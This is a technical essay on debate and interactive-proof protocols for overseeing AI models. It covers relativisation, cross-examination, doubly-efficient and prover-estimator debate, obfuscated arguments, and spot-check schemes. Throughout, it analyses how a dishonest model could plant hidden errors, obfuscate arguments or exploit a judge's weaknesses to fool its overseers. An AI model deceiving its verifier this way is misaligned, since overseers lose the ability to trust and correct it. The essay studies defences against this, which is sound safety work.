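
The prover's polynomials pass every check on the sums ($1+3=4$, then $5+6=11$, then $0+12=12$). But each false polynomial leaves the prover with another false claim to defend, unless the verifier's random point is one where the false and true polynomials agree. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one point, so with 101 points to choose from, this happens with probability at most 1/101 per round, or less than 3 per cent in total. At the end, the verifier computes $g(5,7,3)$ itself, gets 32 instead of 36, and rejects the claim.

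The verifier could have counted the versions directly when there were only three optional clauses, but 100 optional clauses give $2^{100}$ versions, and the protocol still takes only 100 rounds. Shamir's extension treats "for every" as a product of the values at 0 and 1 and "there exists" like OR, and adds steps that keep the degree of the polynomials low.

### The question that a lawyer cannot answer

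Suppose that a lawyer decides which versions are acceptable, and nobody has a formula for the lawyer's judgement. That judgement, $\mathcal{O}(x_1,x_2,x_3)$, replaces the polynomial $g$. A sufficiently powerful prover can still carry out its side of the conversation. Aaronson and Wigderson point out in *Algebrization* that the verifier uses its own description of the formula only in the last step. In that step of our example, it would have to ask the lawyer about the version $(5,7,3)$. The lawyer can judge a contract with or without a liability cap, but $x_1=5$ does not describe a contract.

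It is possible to define an answer. Exactly one polynomial has degree at most 1 in each variable and matches the lawyer on all the real versions:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{O}}(z) = \sum_{x\in\{0,1\}^n} \mathcal{O}(x) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(x_i z_i + (1-x_i)(1-z_i)\big)$$

At a point like $(5,7,3)$, every term in the product is nonzero, so each of the lawyer's $2^n$ verdicts affects the result. To compute it, a verifier would have to ask the lawyer about every possible version. The prover could report the value instead, but the verifier couldn't check it.

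This obstacle alone does not show that every other method fails. Fortnow and Sipser had already shown that in 1986, by constructing an oracle for which some problem in co-NP has no interactive proof. (Co-NP contains claims whose counterexamples are easy to check, such as "no version of this contract is acceptable".) They conjectured that some co-NP problems had no interactive proof even without an oracle, but Fortnow helped disprove this three years later.

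Their oracle was specially constructed, but the trouble arises for almost every oracle. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, showed that IP and PSPACE differ with probability 1 for a random oracle. Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether an oracle answers yes to an odd number of the questions of length $n$. This is easy for a machine with little memory, which can ask the questions one by one and keep track of whether the number of yeses so far is odd.

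A verifier cannot do this, even with a prover's help. With $n=20$ there are 1,048,576 possible questions, and a verifier that makes 1,000 queries asks any particular one with an average probability of about 0.1 per cent. Suppose the count is odd and an honest prover convinces the verifier with probability above two-thirds. Now change the oracle's answer to one question that the verifier rarely asks. The count becomes even, so the claim is false, but a dishonest prover can behave exactly as the honest one did. The verifier can detect the change only if it asks that question, so it still accepts with probability well above one-third. Chang and colleagues show that any given verifier fails in this way on at least a third of oracles at every sufficiently large length. As more lengths are considered, the chance that the verifier never fails on a random oracle falls to zero.

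### Why debate survives

Chang and colleagues also found a version of the single-prover result that holds for every oracle. It requires only that the verifier accept true claims more than half the time and false claims less than half the time, however small the margin.

The method checks a computation by repeatedly halving it, and uses no polynomials. Suppose the prover claims to know the result of a computation with $2^{20}$ steps. It states what the machine's memory contained halfway through, and the verifier tosses a coin to decide which half to examine. They then do the same with that half. After 20 rounds a single step remains, which the verifier checks directly, querying the oracle if the step calls for it. If the claimed result is wrong, at least one half must contain an error, and so must at least one half of that half, down to a single step. But the coin tosses may have only about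 one chance in a million of leading to that step, so the verifier would have to repeat the whole procedure about a million times to have a reasonable chance of finding the error.

A second prover trying to expose the error can replace the coin and pick the faulty half each time. After 20 choices, the verifier reaches a wrong step. This is the simplest form of debate, and it does not depend on the structure of the oracle.

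Irving, Christiano and Amodei published the general theorem, DEBATE = PSPACE, in 2018. DEBATE is the class of problems that a polynomial-time verifier can decide by watching two competing provers play perfectly. The proof matches turns in the debate with the quantifiers in the formula above. One prover chooses the $x$'s and tries to make $\varphi$ true, while its opponent chooses the $y$'s and tries to make it false. The statement is true exactly when the first prover can force a win. The provers choose only zeros and ones, so if $\varphi$ contains an oracle, the verifier's queries are always real questions. In the contract example, one prover may settle some clauses and its opponent others, and the lawyer then judges an actual contract.

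For this to cover all of PSPACE, every problem in the class must reduce to such a formula, even with an oracle. Fortnow gives a lemma showing this, and the translation itself requires no queries. In the other direction, a machine with polynomial memory can decide any debate by working through the possible moves. The equality holds only if the machine cannot put exponentially long questions to the oracle, because otherwise it could use answers that the verifier has no time to request. This restriction matters little here, since no human could read such a question.

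Debate requires other assumptions. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that it needs two models with equal abilities and proper incentives, and that one of them must be truthful. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already noted that their approach relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Their theorem also assumes that the provers have unlimited computing power, which later protocols replace with realistic limits.

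### Cross-examination and larger classes

The same is true of NEXP. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that a verifier can check any problem in this class by questioning two provers who cooperate but cannot communicate. Their proof also uses polynomials, and Chang and colleagues showed that the result fails for almost all oracles.

*Cross-examination*, which Barnes and Christiano proposed in 2020, makes the provers compete instead and lets each question the other. A prover must answer each question without seeing its earlier answers. Suppose it claims to have a timetable with $2^{100}$ entries and no clashes. Its opponent asks for the time of one event, then separately for the time of another. If the two events clash, the opponent shows the verifier those two answers. A prover that remembered the first question could move the second event to avoid the clash. Without that memory, it has to commit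 to a single timetable, even though the timetable is too large to write out. If human judgement decides whether two events clash, the verifier can query that judgement about the pair.

In 2025 the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, compared what each class requires with and without an oracle:

| Class | Sufficient without an oracle | Sufficient with any oracle |
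|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two cooperating provers who cannot communicate | Two competing provers who can question each other |
| RE | Two cooperating provers with shared quantum entanglement | Two competing provers who can point to entries in a table of unlimited size |

RE contains every problem for which a program with no limit on time or memory can eventually confirm a yes answer, such as whether another program ever stops. The team treats the RE row as a curiosity, since no real computer has unlimited memory. In the other two rows, competition between the provers replaces the polynomials.

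### The relativisation heuristic

AISI's alignment team concludes from this that, as a general rule, a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Chen and colleagues quote this rule. The argument is that the verifier in these settings depends on human judgement, and although people can answer questions, nobody can write a person down as a circuit and evaluate the circuit at field points.

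The team calls the rule a heuristic and concedes several limits. The team has no precise definition of a non-relativising result. Someone may also find a useful application that breaks the rule, which would be welcome because non-relativising techniques are often stronger. Finally, the rule covers only cases where the verifier is something like a human. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, for example, train models to prove their answers to a formal verifier, and ordinary interactive proofs can work in that setting.

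Relativising does not by itself make a method safe. A shared oracle represents human intuition and its limits but not the limits of the machines' own intuition, so a later model uses two oracles. AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* describes debate, cross-examination and their successors as all insufficient in some way.

A more basic objection is that a brain is a physical system and nothing like a random oracle. Hartmanis and colleagues argue that ordinary computation is "coherent", meaning that each step depends only on a little information near where the machine is working. An oracle's answer depends on the entire question at once, which destroys this property. Coherence also lets mathematicians compress a long computation into a short formula and turn the formula into a polynomial. If a neuroscientist could give the verifier a manageable circuit for the lawyer's judgement,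 the verifier could evaluate it at $(5,7,3)$, and a single prover would be enough.

The objection is right about the negative results. Chang and colleagues conclude that random oracles do not reliably predict what is true without an oracle, since IP = PSPACE is a theorem in that setting but is false for almost every oracle. Their counting argument also relies on changing one answer without changing the others. A lawyer who rejects one contract because it has no right to terminate will probably reject many similar ones, so one answer is evidence about others. A proof that something is impossible with a random oracle therefore does not show that it is impossible with a lawyer.

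But the objection does not weaken the positive results. DEBATE = PSPACE holds for every function, so it holds for a lawyer's judgements however the brain works. Even if a circuit for those judgements exists, it doesn't help a verifier that cannot obtain it. A protocol that relied on regularities in human judgement would need evidence that they hold, including on the unusual questions that training leads the policy to raise. The heuristic is most persuasive as a rule about what to assume when that evidence is missing. It is much less persuasive for a reward model whose developer holds the weights, since those weights are already the circuit.

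### A judge with a polynomial extension

An oracle that also answers queries at non-Boolean points lies between an arbitrary oracle and a fully known circuit. Fortnow argued that the interactive proof results fail to relativise because they depend on algebraic properties that an arbitrary oracle lacks. He rejected a rival explanation that relied on computations being checkable locally. He also showed that IP = PSPACE holds for certain oracles with the right algebraic structure.

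Aaronson and Wigderson turned this into a general definition. For an oracle $A$, a *low-degree extension* $\tilde A$ is a polynomial of low degree that agrees with $A$ on all zeros and ones. A result that one class $C$ lies inside another class $D$ *algebrises* if

$$C^{A} \subseteq D^{\tilde A}$$

for every oracle $A$ and every such extension. Only the machines in $D$ can query the extension. Aaronson and Wigderson explain that they could not prove the interactive proof results under a stricter definition that gives it to both sides.

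IP = PSPACE algebrises, and so does the corresponding theorem for NEXP. The proof is almost the same as before, but in the last step the verifier queries $\tilde A$ at $(5,7,3)$. Aaronson and Wigderson wanted to understand why P versus NP remains unsolved, and showed that algebrising techniques cannot settle it either. For oversight, their definition specifies the extra ability a judge would need for single-prover methods to work.

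With that ability, a single query can give the average of all $2^n$ answers. The query is to the polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable, at the point where every coordinate is one half. In the contract example, $g(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12) = \tfrac34 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac38$, and multiplying by 8 gives the correct count of 3. A lawyer who could answer such a question would in effect have judged every version of the contract. Someone who holds an entire database can compute its extension, a use Chen and colleagues suggest, but nobody knows how to compute the extension of human judgement.

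### The limit on short checks with one prover

The results on PSPACE and NEXP concern computations that may be exponentially long. Checking a contract of 1,000 clauses is a much smaller job, but the company still wants a *succinct* check, in which the verifier takes far less time and makes far fewer queries than the full procedure.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method can provide this for every oracle-aided computation. According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), the theorem applies with a random oracle, covers methods in which the prover and verifier exchange messages, and holds even if the method only has to resist provers with realistic computing power.

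The intuition, according to Chen and colleagues, is that if a computation makes many queries and its output depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer. Chiesa and colleagues take an example of such a computation from the original proof. We can picture it with a table that has $2^m$ rows, one for each possible drug molecule, and $m$ columns, one for each laboratory test. The oracle fills each cell with a random bit, where 0 means the molecule passed that test. The prover claims that some molecule passes every test.

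An honest prover can name the molecule, and $m$ queries will confirm the claim. But about 37 per cent of random tables contain no such molecule. These tables still have, on average, about $m$ rows with exactly one failure. A dishonest prover with enough time can find one of these rows, pretend that the failure was a pass, and otherwise behave exactly like an honest prover. Only a query to that one cell reveals the lie. With 1,000 tests, a verifier that makes 50 queries in the row has about a 5 per cent chance of making the right one, as with the planted clause in the contract. The prover's messages cannot narrow the search, since they are the ones an honest prover would send if the failure really were a pass. (The theorem for provers with realistic computing power needs a more careful argument, because they could not search so many rows.)

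In the contract procedure, as in this computation, one changed answer can reverse the verdict, because the procedure accepts a draft only if every clause passes. Lawyers' answers are not random bits, so the theorem leaves open whether a single model could convince a company about its contracts with only a few queries. But it implies that any method for doing so must use some further fact about the lawyers or the procedure, or bring in another party, such as a second model with a reason to point out the bad clause.

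## Checking long work with few judgements when two models compete

DEBATE = PSPACE holds with any oracle, but the theorem assumes provers with unlimited computing power and does not count the verifier's queries. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' *doubly-efficient debate*, the honest model does little more computation than the task requires, and the number of human judgements need not grow with the length of the task.

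### One disputed step

Suppose model A claims that the draft contract passes the company's checking procedure, and model B denies it. The simplest protocol has three steps:

1. A writes out the whole run of the procedure, up to the final verdict. Wherever the procedure asks a lawyer about a clause, A writes down the answer it predicts.
2. B names one step that it claims is wrong.
3. The verifier checks only that step. If the step is ordinary computation, the verifier repeats it. If it is a predicted answer, the verifier puts the question to a lawyer. A wins if the step is right, and B wins if it is wrong.

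If the draft really passes, an honest A can write a record with no mistakes, and the verifier will find no mistake in any step B names. If the draft fails, a record that ends in "pass" must contain a mistake. B can find the first mistake by running the procedure itself and comparing the two records. Everything before that step is correct, so the verifier can see that the step is wrong without rechecking the earlier ones.

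The verifier makes at most one query. For a procedure of $T$ steps whose questions are at most $l$ bits long, each honest model needs time of order $T \log T$, and the verifier needs time of order $l \log T$. The verifier must be able to look up single entries in a long record without reading the rest.

Theorem 5.1 of the paper covers the halving protocol from the previous section, in which A states only what the machine's memory contained halfway through and B picks the faulty half. If a machine with an oracle solves a problem in $T$ steps using $S$ bits of memory, the protocol solves it without error. The honest models again need time of order $T \log T$, the verifier needs time of order $S \log T$, and the number of queries is constant. A no longer has to submit a full record, but the verifier must read about $\log_2 T$ snapshots of the memory.

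In both protocols the honest model can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this as a formal version of the hope that telling the truth is easier than lying.

A predicts 1,000 answers about the contract, and B may predict as many to find a mistake, but the verifier asks a paid lawyer only one question. A contract of 100,000 clauses would still require only one answer from a lawyer. After training, the company runs the debate without asking any lawyers and trusts A's output unless B points out a flaw.

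The protocol also works if A drafts the contract. A first submits the draft, and the two models then debate whether it passes. The same applies to any problem whose solution people could verify with enough time, provided A can write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge.

### When lawyers disagree

With a stochastic oracle, B cannot simply call a predicted answer wrong, because either answer might come up. A therefore predicts a probability, and the protocol changes as follows:

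1. At each step $t$, A states a probability $\hat p_t$ that the answer is yes, given the answers recorded so far.
2. Each model picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If the result is at most $\hat p_t$, they record a yes.
3. B either accepts the step or disputes $\hat p_t$, which ends the debate. The verifier then puts the question to many raters and compares the share who say yes with A's prediction.

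If B never disputes a step, the last recorded answer is the verdict.

Suppose A predicts that 80 per cent of lawyers would pass clause 731, and the two models pick the numbers 0.62 and 0.85. These add up to 1.47. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.47, which is below 0.80, so the models record a pass. The remainder is evenly spread between 0 and 1 as long as at least one of the models picks its number at random. Without this joint coin toss, A could state honest probabilities and then record whichever answers suited it.

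A dishonest A could still shade every prediction by an amount too small for the raters to detect. Over $T$ steps, errors of size $1/T$ can add up to a large change in the verdict. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the procedure $M$ to be *K-Lipschitz*, which limits how much small changes in the raters' answers can affect its output. For every other oracle $\mathcal{O}'$,

$$\sup_x \big|\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}}(x)=1] - \Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}'}(x)=1]\big| \;<\; K\, \sup_z \big|\Pr[\mathcal{O}(z)=1]-\Pr[\mathcal{O}'(z)=1]\big|$$

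The left side is the largest change in the chance of a "pass" verdict on any input. The right side is $K$ times the largest change in the chance of a yes to any single question.

The contract procedure does badly on this measure. If each of 1,000 clauses passes with probability 0.9999, the draft passes with probability 0.905. Lowering each clause's probability by 0.001 reduces the draft's to 0.333, a drop 572 times as large as the change to each clause. In the worst case $K$ is about 1,000, the number of clauses. A procedure that picked one clause at random and asked a single lawyer about it would have a $K$ of about 1 but would usually miss a planted clause.

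Voting inside the procedure helps lower $K$. Suppose the procedure takes 41 votes on each clause, and 80 per cent of lawyers would pass any given clause in a particular draft. Small shifts in opinion then rarely change a majority, and $K$ for that draft falls to about 10. It would be higher if the clauses were more disputed. The extra votes cost the company nothing at this stage, because the models predict them.

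### How large a constant can be

The bill comes when B disputes a step. The paper sets $d = \lceil 150K \rceil$ and has the verifier collect

$$r = 192\, d^2 \log 100$$

answers to the disputed question. The verifier rejects A's claim if the share of yes answers differs from $\hat p_t$ by $1/(4d)$ or more. With these settings, an honest A wins with probability at least 3/5, and a dishonest A wins with probability at most 2/5 against an honest B. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap.

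The logarithm in the proof is the natural one. At $K=1$, therefore, $d=150$ and

$$r = 192 \times 150^2 \times 4.605 \approx 19.9 \text{ million}$$

At £40 an answer, settling one disputed step would cost almost £800 million. With $K=10$, the number of answers rises to about 2 billion. The company would do far better to ask 41 lawyers about each of the 1,000 clauses, for 41,000 answers in total. The theorem guarantees only that the number of answers stays fixed as the procedure gets longer, so it starts to save human effort when direct checking would need tens of millions of judgements.

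Part of the figure comes from a loose estimate in the proof. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard alternative, gives the same guarantee for the verifier's check with $32d^2\log 100$ answers, or about 3.3 million. The number of answers still grows with $K^2$, because telling two close probabilities apart takes a number of samples proportional to the inverse square of their difference. At $K=1$ the verifier's threshold is already 1/600.

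The models need even more precision. In the proof, an honest A predicts the share of lawyers who would say yes to within $1/(8d)$, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point at $K=1$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overstate how well AI systems can predict people, and leave open whether rougher predictions would be enough.

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves the protocol correct in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its constants differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the machine-checked ones when in doubt.

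### Reading 23 bits

A second way to measure the work of oversight is to count how much the verifier reads. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the *Debate Query Complexity* of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits, from the input or the models' messages, that a verifier must inspect to decide a debate about it correctly.

They prove that this number is at most

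$$\log_2(\text{size}) + 3$$

where size is the number of gates in a circuit that computes the function. Each gate takes two bits and returns one. The proof uses the same idea as the simplest protocol above. A writes down the output of every gate, and B gives the address of one that it claims is wrong. The verifier reads the address, then the gate's output and its two inputs. A circuit of $2^{20}$ gates, just over a million, needs 20 bits for the address and 3 for the check, making 23 in total.

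No method can do much better. A verifier that reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, can reach at most about $2^\ell$ positions across all possible debates. If the function depends on all $n$ bits of its input, each of those bits must be read in some possible debate, so the verifier needs to read at least about $\log_2 n$ bits. Letting the verifier toss coins lowers this bound by at most 3 bits.

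The same method shortens any debate that already has an efficient verifier. After the original debate, A writes out the verifier's computation gate by gate, and B disputes one gate. This shows that reading a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ is enough for every problem in PSPACE, even if the verifier also receives fixed advice for each input length. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 20 queries for an input of a million bits, regardless of the problem's complexity. That figure is close to the lower bound, but the upper bound depends on the size of the checking circuit and is about 43 if the circuit has $n^2$ gates.

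These numbers do not count human judgements. Of the 23 bits, 20 are an address, which takes no judgement to copy out, and the final check of a gate is mechanical. If a gate stood for a lawyer's verdict on a clause, it would have as many inputs as the clause has bits, perhaps several thousand, and the verifier would have to show the lawyer all of them. One human judgement can therefore require reading far more than 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems the effects of adding queries to human values and of limiting the debaters' computing power, which their theorems leave unbounded.

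### Models that know what people do not

In the protocols that count human judgements, A has to write the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that some of a model's reasoning may not break down this way. It replies that if human judgement and the model's reasoning are both computations, a human-judgeable version should exist and be at most polynomially longer. That can still be far too long, because a model may have picked up a reliable shortcut from its training data that a person would need a large part of that data to justify.

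The post represents this with two oracles. The human oracle $\mathcal{O}$ and the models' oracle, written here as $\mathcal{O}_{\text{AI}}$, can each answer yes, no or "don't know". The models' oracle knows everything the human oracle knows, and more. A program can replace any query to $\mathcal{O}_{\text{AI}}$ with a longer sequence of steps that people can judge, and the post states the resources this takes.

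Suppose A checks the contract with 1,000 queries to $\mathcal{O}_{\text{AI}}$, such as whether a foreign court would enforce a certain clause. Justifying each answer to a lawyer takes another 1,000 steps, so the full argument has a million steps. A recursive debate seems to avoid most of them. A writes the 1,000 short answers, B disputes one, and A expands only that answer into its 1,000-step justification. B then disputes one of those steps, and a lawyer checks it. A has written 2,000 steps instead of a million, and more levels of recursion would save more.

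This works only if B can tell which of the short answers is wrong. B can do this when there is one oracle, because A's predictions are about questions that B can also answer. When there are two, A can fill its record with questions that even $\mathcal{O}_{\text{AI}}$ would answer with "don't know", and give a confident answer to each. Both models may then be sure that one of the answers is false without either knowing which.

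Barnes and Christiano ran debates with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In *Debate update* (2020), they named this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

In the standard example, A claims that a number $N$ is prime, but $N$ is the product of two large, secret, randomly chosen primes. A divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. B can use a fast test to show that $N$ is not prime, but the test doesn't find the factors and no known efficient method can, so B can't identify a range that contains one. If B picks a range at random, A divides it into ten again. After six rounds, B has about one chance in a million of having picked a range that contains a factor every time.

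A possible remedy is for B to test A by multiplying two primes of its own choosing and asking a fresh copy of A, which has not seen the debate, about the factors of the result. B knows the answer, so if A could solve problems of this kind, B would find out. This works only if B can produce solved problems that A cannot distinguish from the real ones, and for some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, even one solved example is hard to produce. A might also just answer "I don't know". In the discussion under the post, its authors reply that repeated failures on similar problems would count against A, but that they do not know how to define "similar" usefully.

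### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol, first published in 2025, in which B only has to say how likely each part of A's argument is to be true, and does not have to find the error.

1. A, the *prover*, answers the original question, and B, the *estimator*, gives a probability for the answer.
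2. A breaks the question into $q$ subclaims. B gives a joint probability distribution over which of them are true.
3. A picks a subclaim on which it believes B's probability is wrong, and says whether the probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 on that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge.

At the start, A earns a reward if its answer matches a yes or no drawn from B's first probability. After that, A gains when it correctly predicts the direction of an error in B's probabilities and loses when it predicts the wrong direction. Each round before the last tests B's probability for a claim against the probabilities B gives for that claim's subclaims, and the last round uses a single human judgement instead.

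In the prime number example, B can assign a probability of 0 to $N$ being prime. When A divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges, B answers that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to contain it. The claim that a given range has no factor then has a probability of 0.9, and the claim that all ten have none has a probability of 0, which matches B's first answer.

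No reply gives A an average gain. If it picks a range and says that 0.9 is too low, it will be right nine times in ten, gaining 0.1 each time, and lose 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. A could do better only if it had some information about where the factor was, and the argument was obfuscated because it had none.

The general proof starts with uniform probabilities for B and corrects them repeatedly. Whenever a simple test that uses A's abilities can distinguish them, on average, from the true answers, the construction adjusts them to remove that difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the corrections must stop after a limited number of rounds, when no such test can distinguish B's probabilities from the true answers. Nobody can run this construction, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable B exists, but training would have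 to find it.

### The price of stability

B can use the same tactic against an honest argument. Suppose all 1,000 clauses of the contract are sound, and A answers that they are. B answers that exactly one clause is bad and that each is equally likely to be bad. B's probability that the whole contract is sound is then 0, which is completely wrong, but its probability that any given clause is sound is 0.999, which is wrong by only 0.001. A has the correct answer for every clause but cannot point to a large error in B's probability for any of them.

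The protocol therefore guarantees success only for honest arguments that are *stable*. An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, however those errors are correlated. The claim that all 1,000 clauses are sound has $\rho = 1000$. The claim that at least one clause is bad has $\rho = 1$ when exactly one is, because the conclusion can change only if the answer about that clause does.

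The paper's example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two-thirds of them do, the claim fails only if at least a quarter of those are wrong, so $\rho = 4$ regardless of how many studies there are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect such stability in empirical science and in legal arguments that combine many pieces of evidence. They suggest that models could write mathematical proofs, which usually lack this stability, in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check them.

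The main theorem concerns an argument with $m$ levels, each with $q$ subclaims. If A can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is $\rho$-stable, A can secure an average payoff of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,m+1}}$$

whatever B does. (The theorem allows both conditions to fail on a small share of questions.) But for any strategy that A adopts, some B can hold A's average payoff to at most

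$$\frac{\Pr[A \text{ answers correctly}]}{\rho^{\,m+1}} + \eta$$

The number $\eta$ shrinks as B uses more computation. This second bound does not depend on stability, so an unstable argument can make the protocol reject a true claim but does not let A gain from a false one. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and a single debate may still reach the wrong result.

The 2025 preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, and the main theorem did not follow. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error in the proof and fixed it with the definition above, which uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

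The theorem's claim that B needs not much more effort than A holds only when $q$, $\rho$ and $m$ are small. With $\rho=4$ and $m=5$, an A that is always right earns $1/4096$ on average, and being wrong on 1 per cent of questions lowers that average by about $1/410{,}000$. For that difference to matter, $\eta$ must be about as small. The bound on B's computation contains the factor $1/\eta^2$, here about $1.7\times10^{11}$, and the factor $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. These are upper limits, and a trained model might manage with much less, but the proof gives no reason to expect it. The demand on human judges is lower, because each debate uses one judgement and Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of $\rho^m$ debates, about 1,000 here, before it receives a useful signal.

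Barnes objected that the theorem does little to solve her original problem. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that announced the protocol, she praised the technical work but pointed out that a judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. She said the hard part was to accept long honest arguments while rejecting dishonest ones that look the same. The contract example supports her objection. A model that truthfully reports 1,000 sound clauses cannot rely on the theorem unless it finds another, stable argument for the same conclusion. Nobody yet knows how often such arguments exist for the questions that matter.

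### What kind of opponent debate needs

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally able models, one of which must be truthful. This objection is stronger against some debate protocols than others.

When A writes out every step, B can be weaker than A. B needs to follow the procedure and predict human answers, which takes roughly the time of running the procedure once. A can lose even if it is vastly more powerful, because the outcome depends on whether its record contains a mistake. A weaker model from another developer could therefore play B, as long as it was good enough at the individual steps.

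Recursive debate requires much more. The theorem for prover-estimator debate assumes that B can use A's abilities and has extra computation. In the discussion under the post, Irving explained that A should not be able to hide things from B if the two models are similar and B can see A's reasoning or context. He accepted that this fails if A is stronger than B or very different from it. A company could meet the condition by using two copies of one model, but not by using last year's model to check a new one.

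The theorems show that exposing a false claim is a winning strategy that B can carry out, so they don't need to assume that B is inherently honest. The assumption is that training finds this strategy. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore includes "exploration guarantees", evidence that training searches widely enough, among the things debate needs besides the protocol. It also lists a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input. Good human input matters because the protocols treat the oracle's answers as correct, so a persistent error that all the lawyers share would carry through to the result.

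The experimental evidence on training is limited and mixed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a prover and an estimator on questions about long reading passages. Both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and larger models supplied the final judgements. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round, so that the estimator could adapt to the prover, as the theory recommends. The debates still failed to produce truthful reasoning, because the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

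Guan and Hou conclude that gradient-based training may not reach an equilibrium even if it rewards honesty, and that small scale was not the only reason training failed to reach it in their experiments. Their result is a warning about training and does not contradict the theorem, which assumes a prover that can answer every subclaim. That assumption is demanding for a model with a billion parameters reading passages of several thousand words. They also trained the estimator to match labels from the larger models, whereas in the theory it learns from the payoffs of the debate.

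More capable models have given better results in a simpler test. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* used Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters, with weaker models as judges, on programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Instead of training the debaters, which would take more compute, the researchers generated several candidate outputs and selected the best. Choosing from ten candidates raised accuracy by 20 to 40 per cent, and debates with more turns were harder to win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. These debates between a proposer and a critic show that competition can help a weak judge, but they do not test whether one human judgement can replace thousands.

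B's willingness to object matters most after training, when the company trusts A's output unless B objects. B may stay silent because the contract is sound, because it missed a planted clause, or because training never taught it to object. Without a lawyer's answer, the company cannot tell which reason applies.

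## Checking long work with a single untrusted model

If the company cannot count on B to object, it has to check A's work without an opponent. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no method can do this with few queries for every oracle-aided computation. Researchers who drop the second model therefore have to assume something more about the procedure, the overseer or the machine that runs the model. Three papers from 2026 do so in four ways. In the table, ε is the fraction of the overseer's answers that could change without changing the verdict.

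| Method | Main extra assumptions | Questions the verifier puts to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Commit and spot-check | The verdict tolerates a fraction ε of wrong answers, and the model cannot break a hash function | About 2/ε |
| Low-degree oracle | The overseer is a polynomial | 1 |
| Signed answers | An honest signer | None |
| Rewinding | The verdict tolerates a fraction ε of wrong answers, and the verifier controls the model's machine | About 1.8/ε |

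### Commit first, then spot-check

Chen and colleagues call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of its oracle answers change. The contract procedure, which rejects a draft over a single bad clause, doesn't have this property. A procedure that allows some bad clauses might have it. Suppose a company has 10,000 clauses in its supply agreements and wants to know whether at least 95 per cent of them meet its drafting standard. If 9,700 do, changing any 100 answers still leaves at least 9,600 passes, so the verdict stays the same even if 1 per cent of the answers are wrong.

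The protocol for such computations has five steps:

1. The verifier picks a hash function at random and sends it to the model.
2. The model runs the whole procedure and records all 10,000 questions and answers. It condenses this record into one short string and sends the string to the verifier.
3. The model proves that it knows a record that matches the string and makes the procedure output "pass".
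4. The verifier picks 2/ε = 200 entries at random, and the model reveals them.
5. The verifier puts those 200 questions to lawyers and accepts only if every recorded answer matches theirs.

The string in step 2 commits the model to its answers before it knows which ones the verifier will check. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two texts that give the same string. The model hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one string remains. With 10,000 entries, this takes 14 rounds of pairing. To reveal an entry, the model supplies it along with 14 other hashes, and the verifier uses them to recompute the final string. If the model had altered the entry, the result would not match the string from step 2.

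In step 3, the record already contains the answers, so the claim to be proved involves only a hash function and an ordinary program. The model can therefore use powerful proof methods that fail when an oracle is present. Chen and colleagues use a protocol that Kilian published in 1992. The string is so much shorter than the record that many records would match it, so the model has to show that it *knows* a suitable one.

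Now suppose the agreements do not meet the standard, and fall far enough short that the verdict is robust. Any record that still leads to "pass" must then contain wrong answers in more than 1 per cent of its entries. The chance that 200 random checks miss all of them is at most

$$(1-0.01)^{200} \approx 0.134$$

which is just below the general bound of $1/e^2$, or 13.5 per cent. With 459 checks the chance falls below 1 per cent, and with 1,375 it falls below one in a million. These numbers would be the same for 10 million clauses.

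An honest model can also fail the spot-check. In the theorem, the model can query the oracle directly, but a model that has only learned to predict lawyers will sometimes be wrong, and one mismatch is enough for rejection. If 99.9 per cent of its predictions are right, an honest record passes 200 checks about 82 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, that falls to 13 per cent. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but it would then need more checks to distinguish tolerable error rates from intolerable ones. The theorem also assumes a fixed oracle, so disagreement among lawyers causes the same problem.

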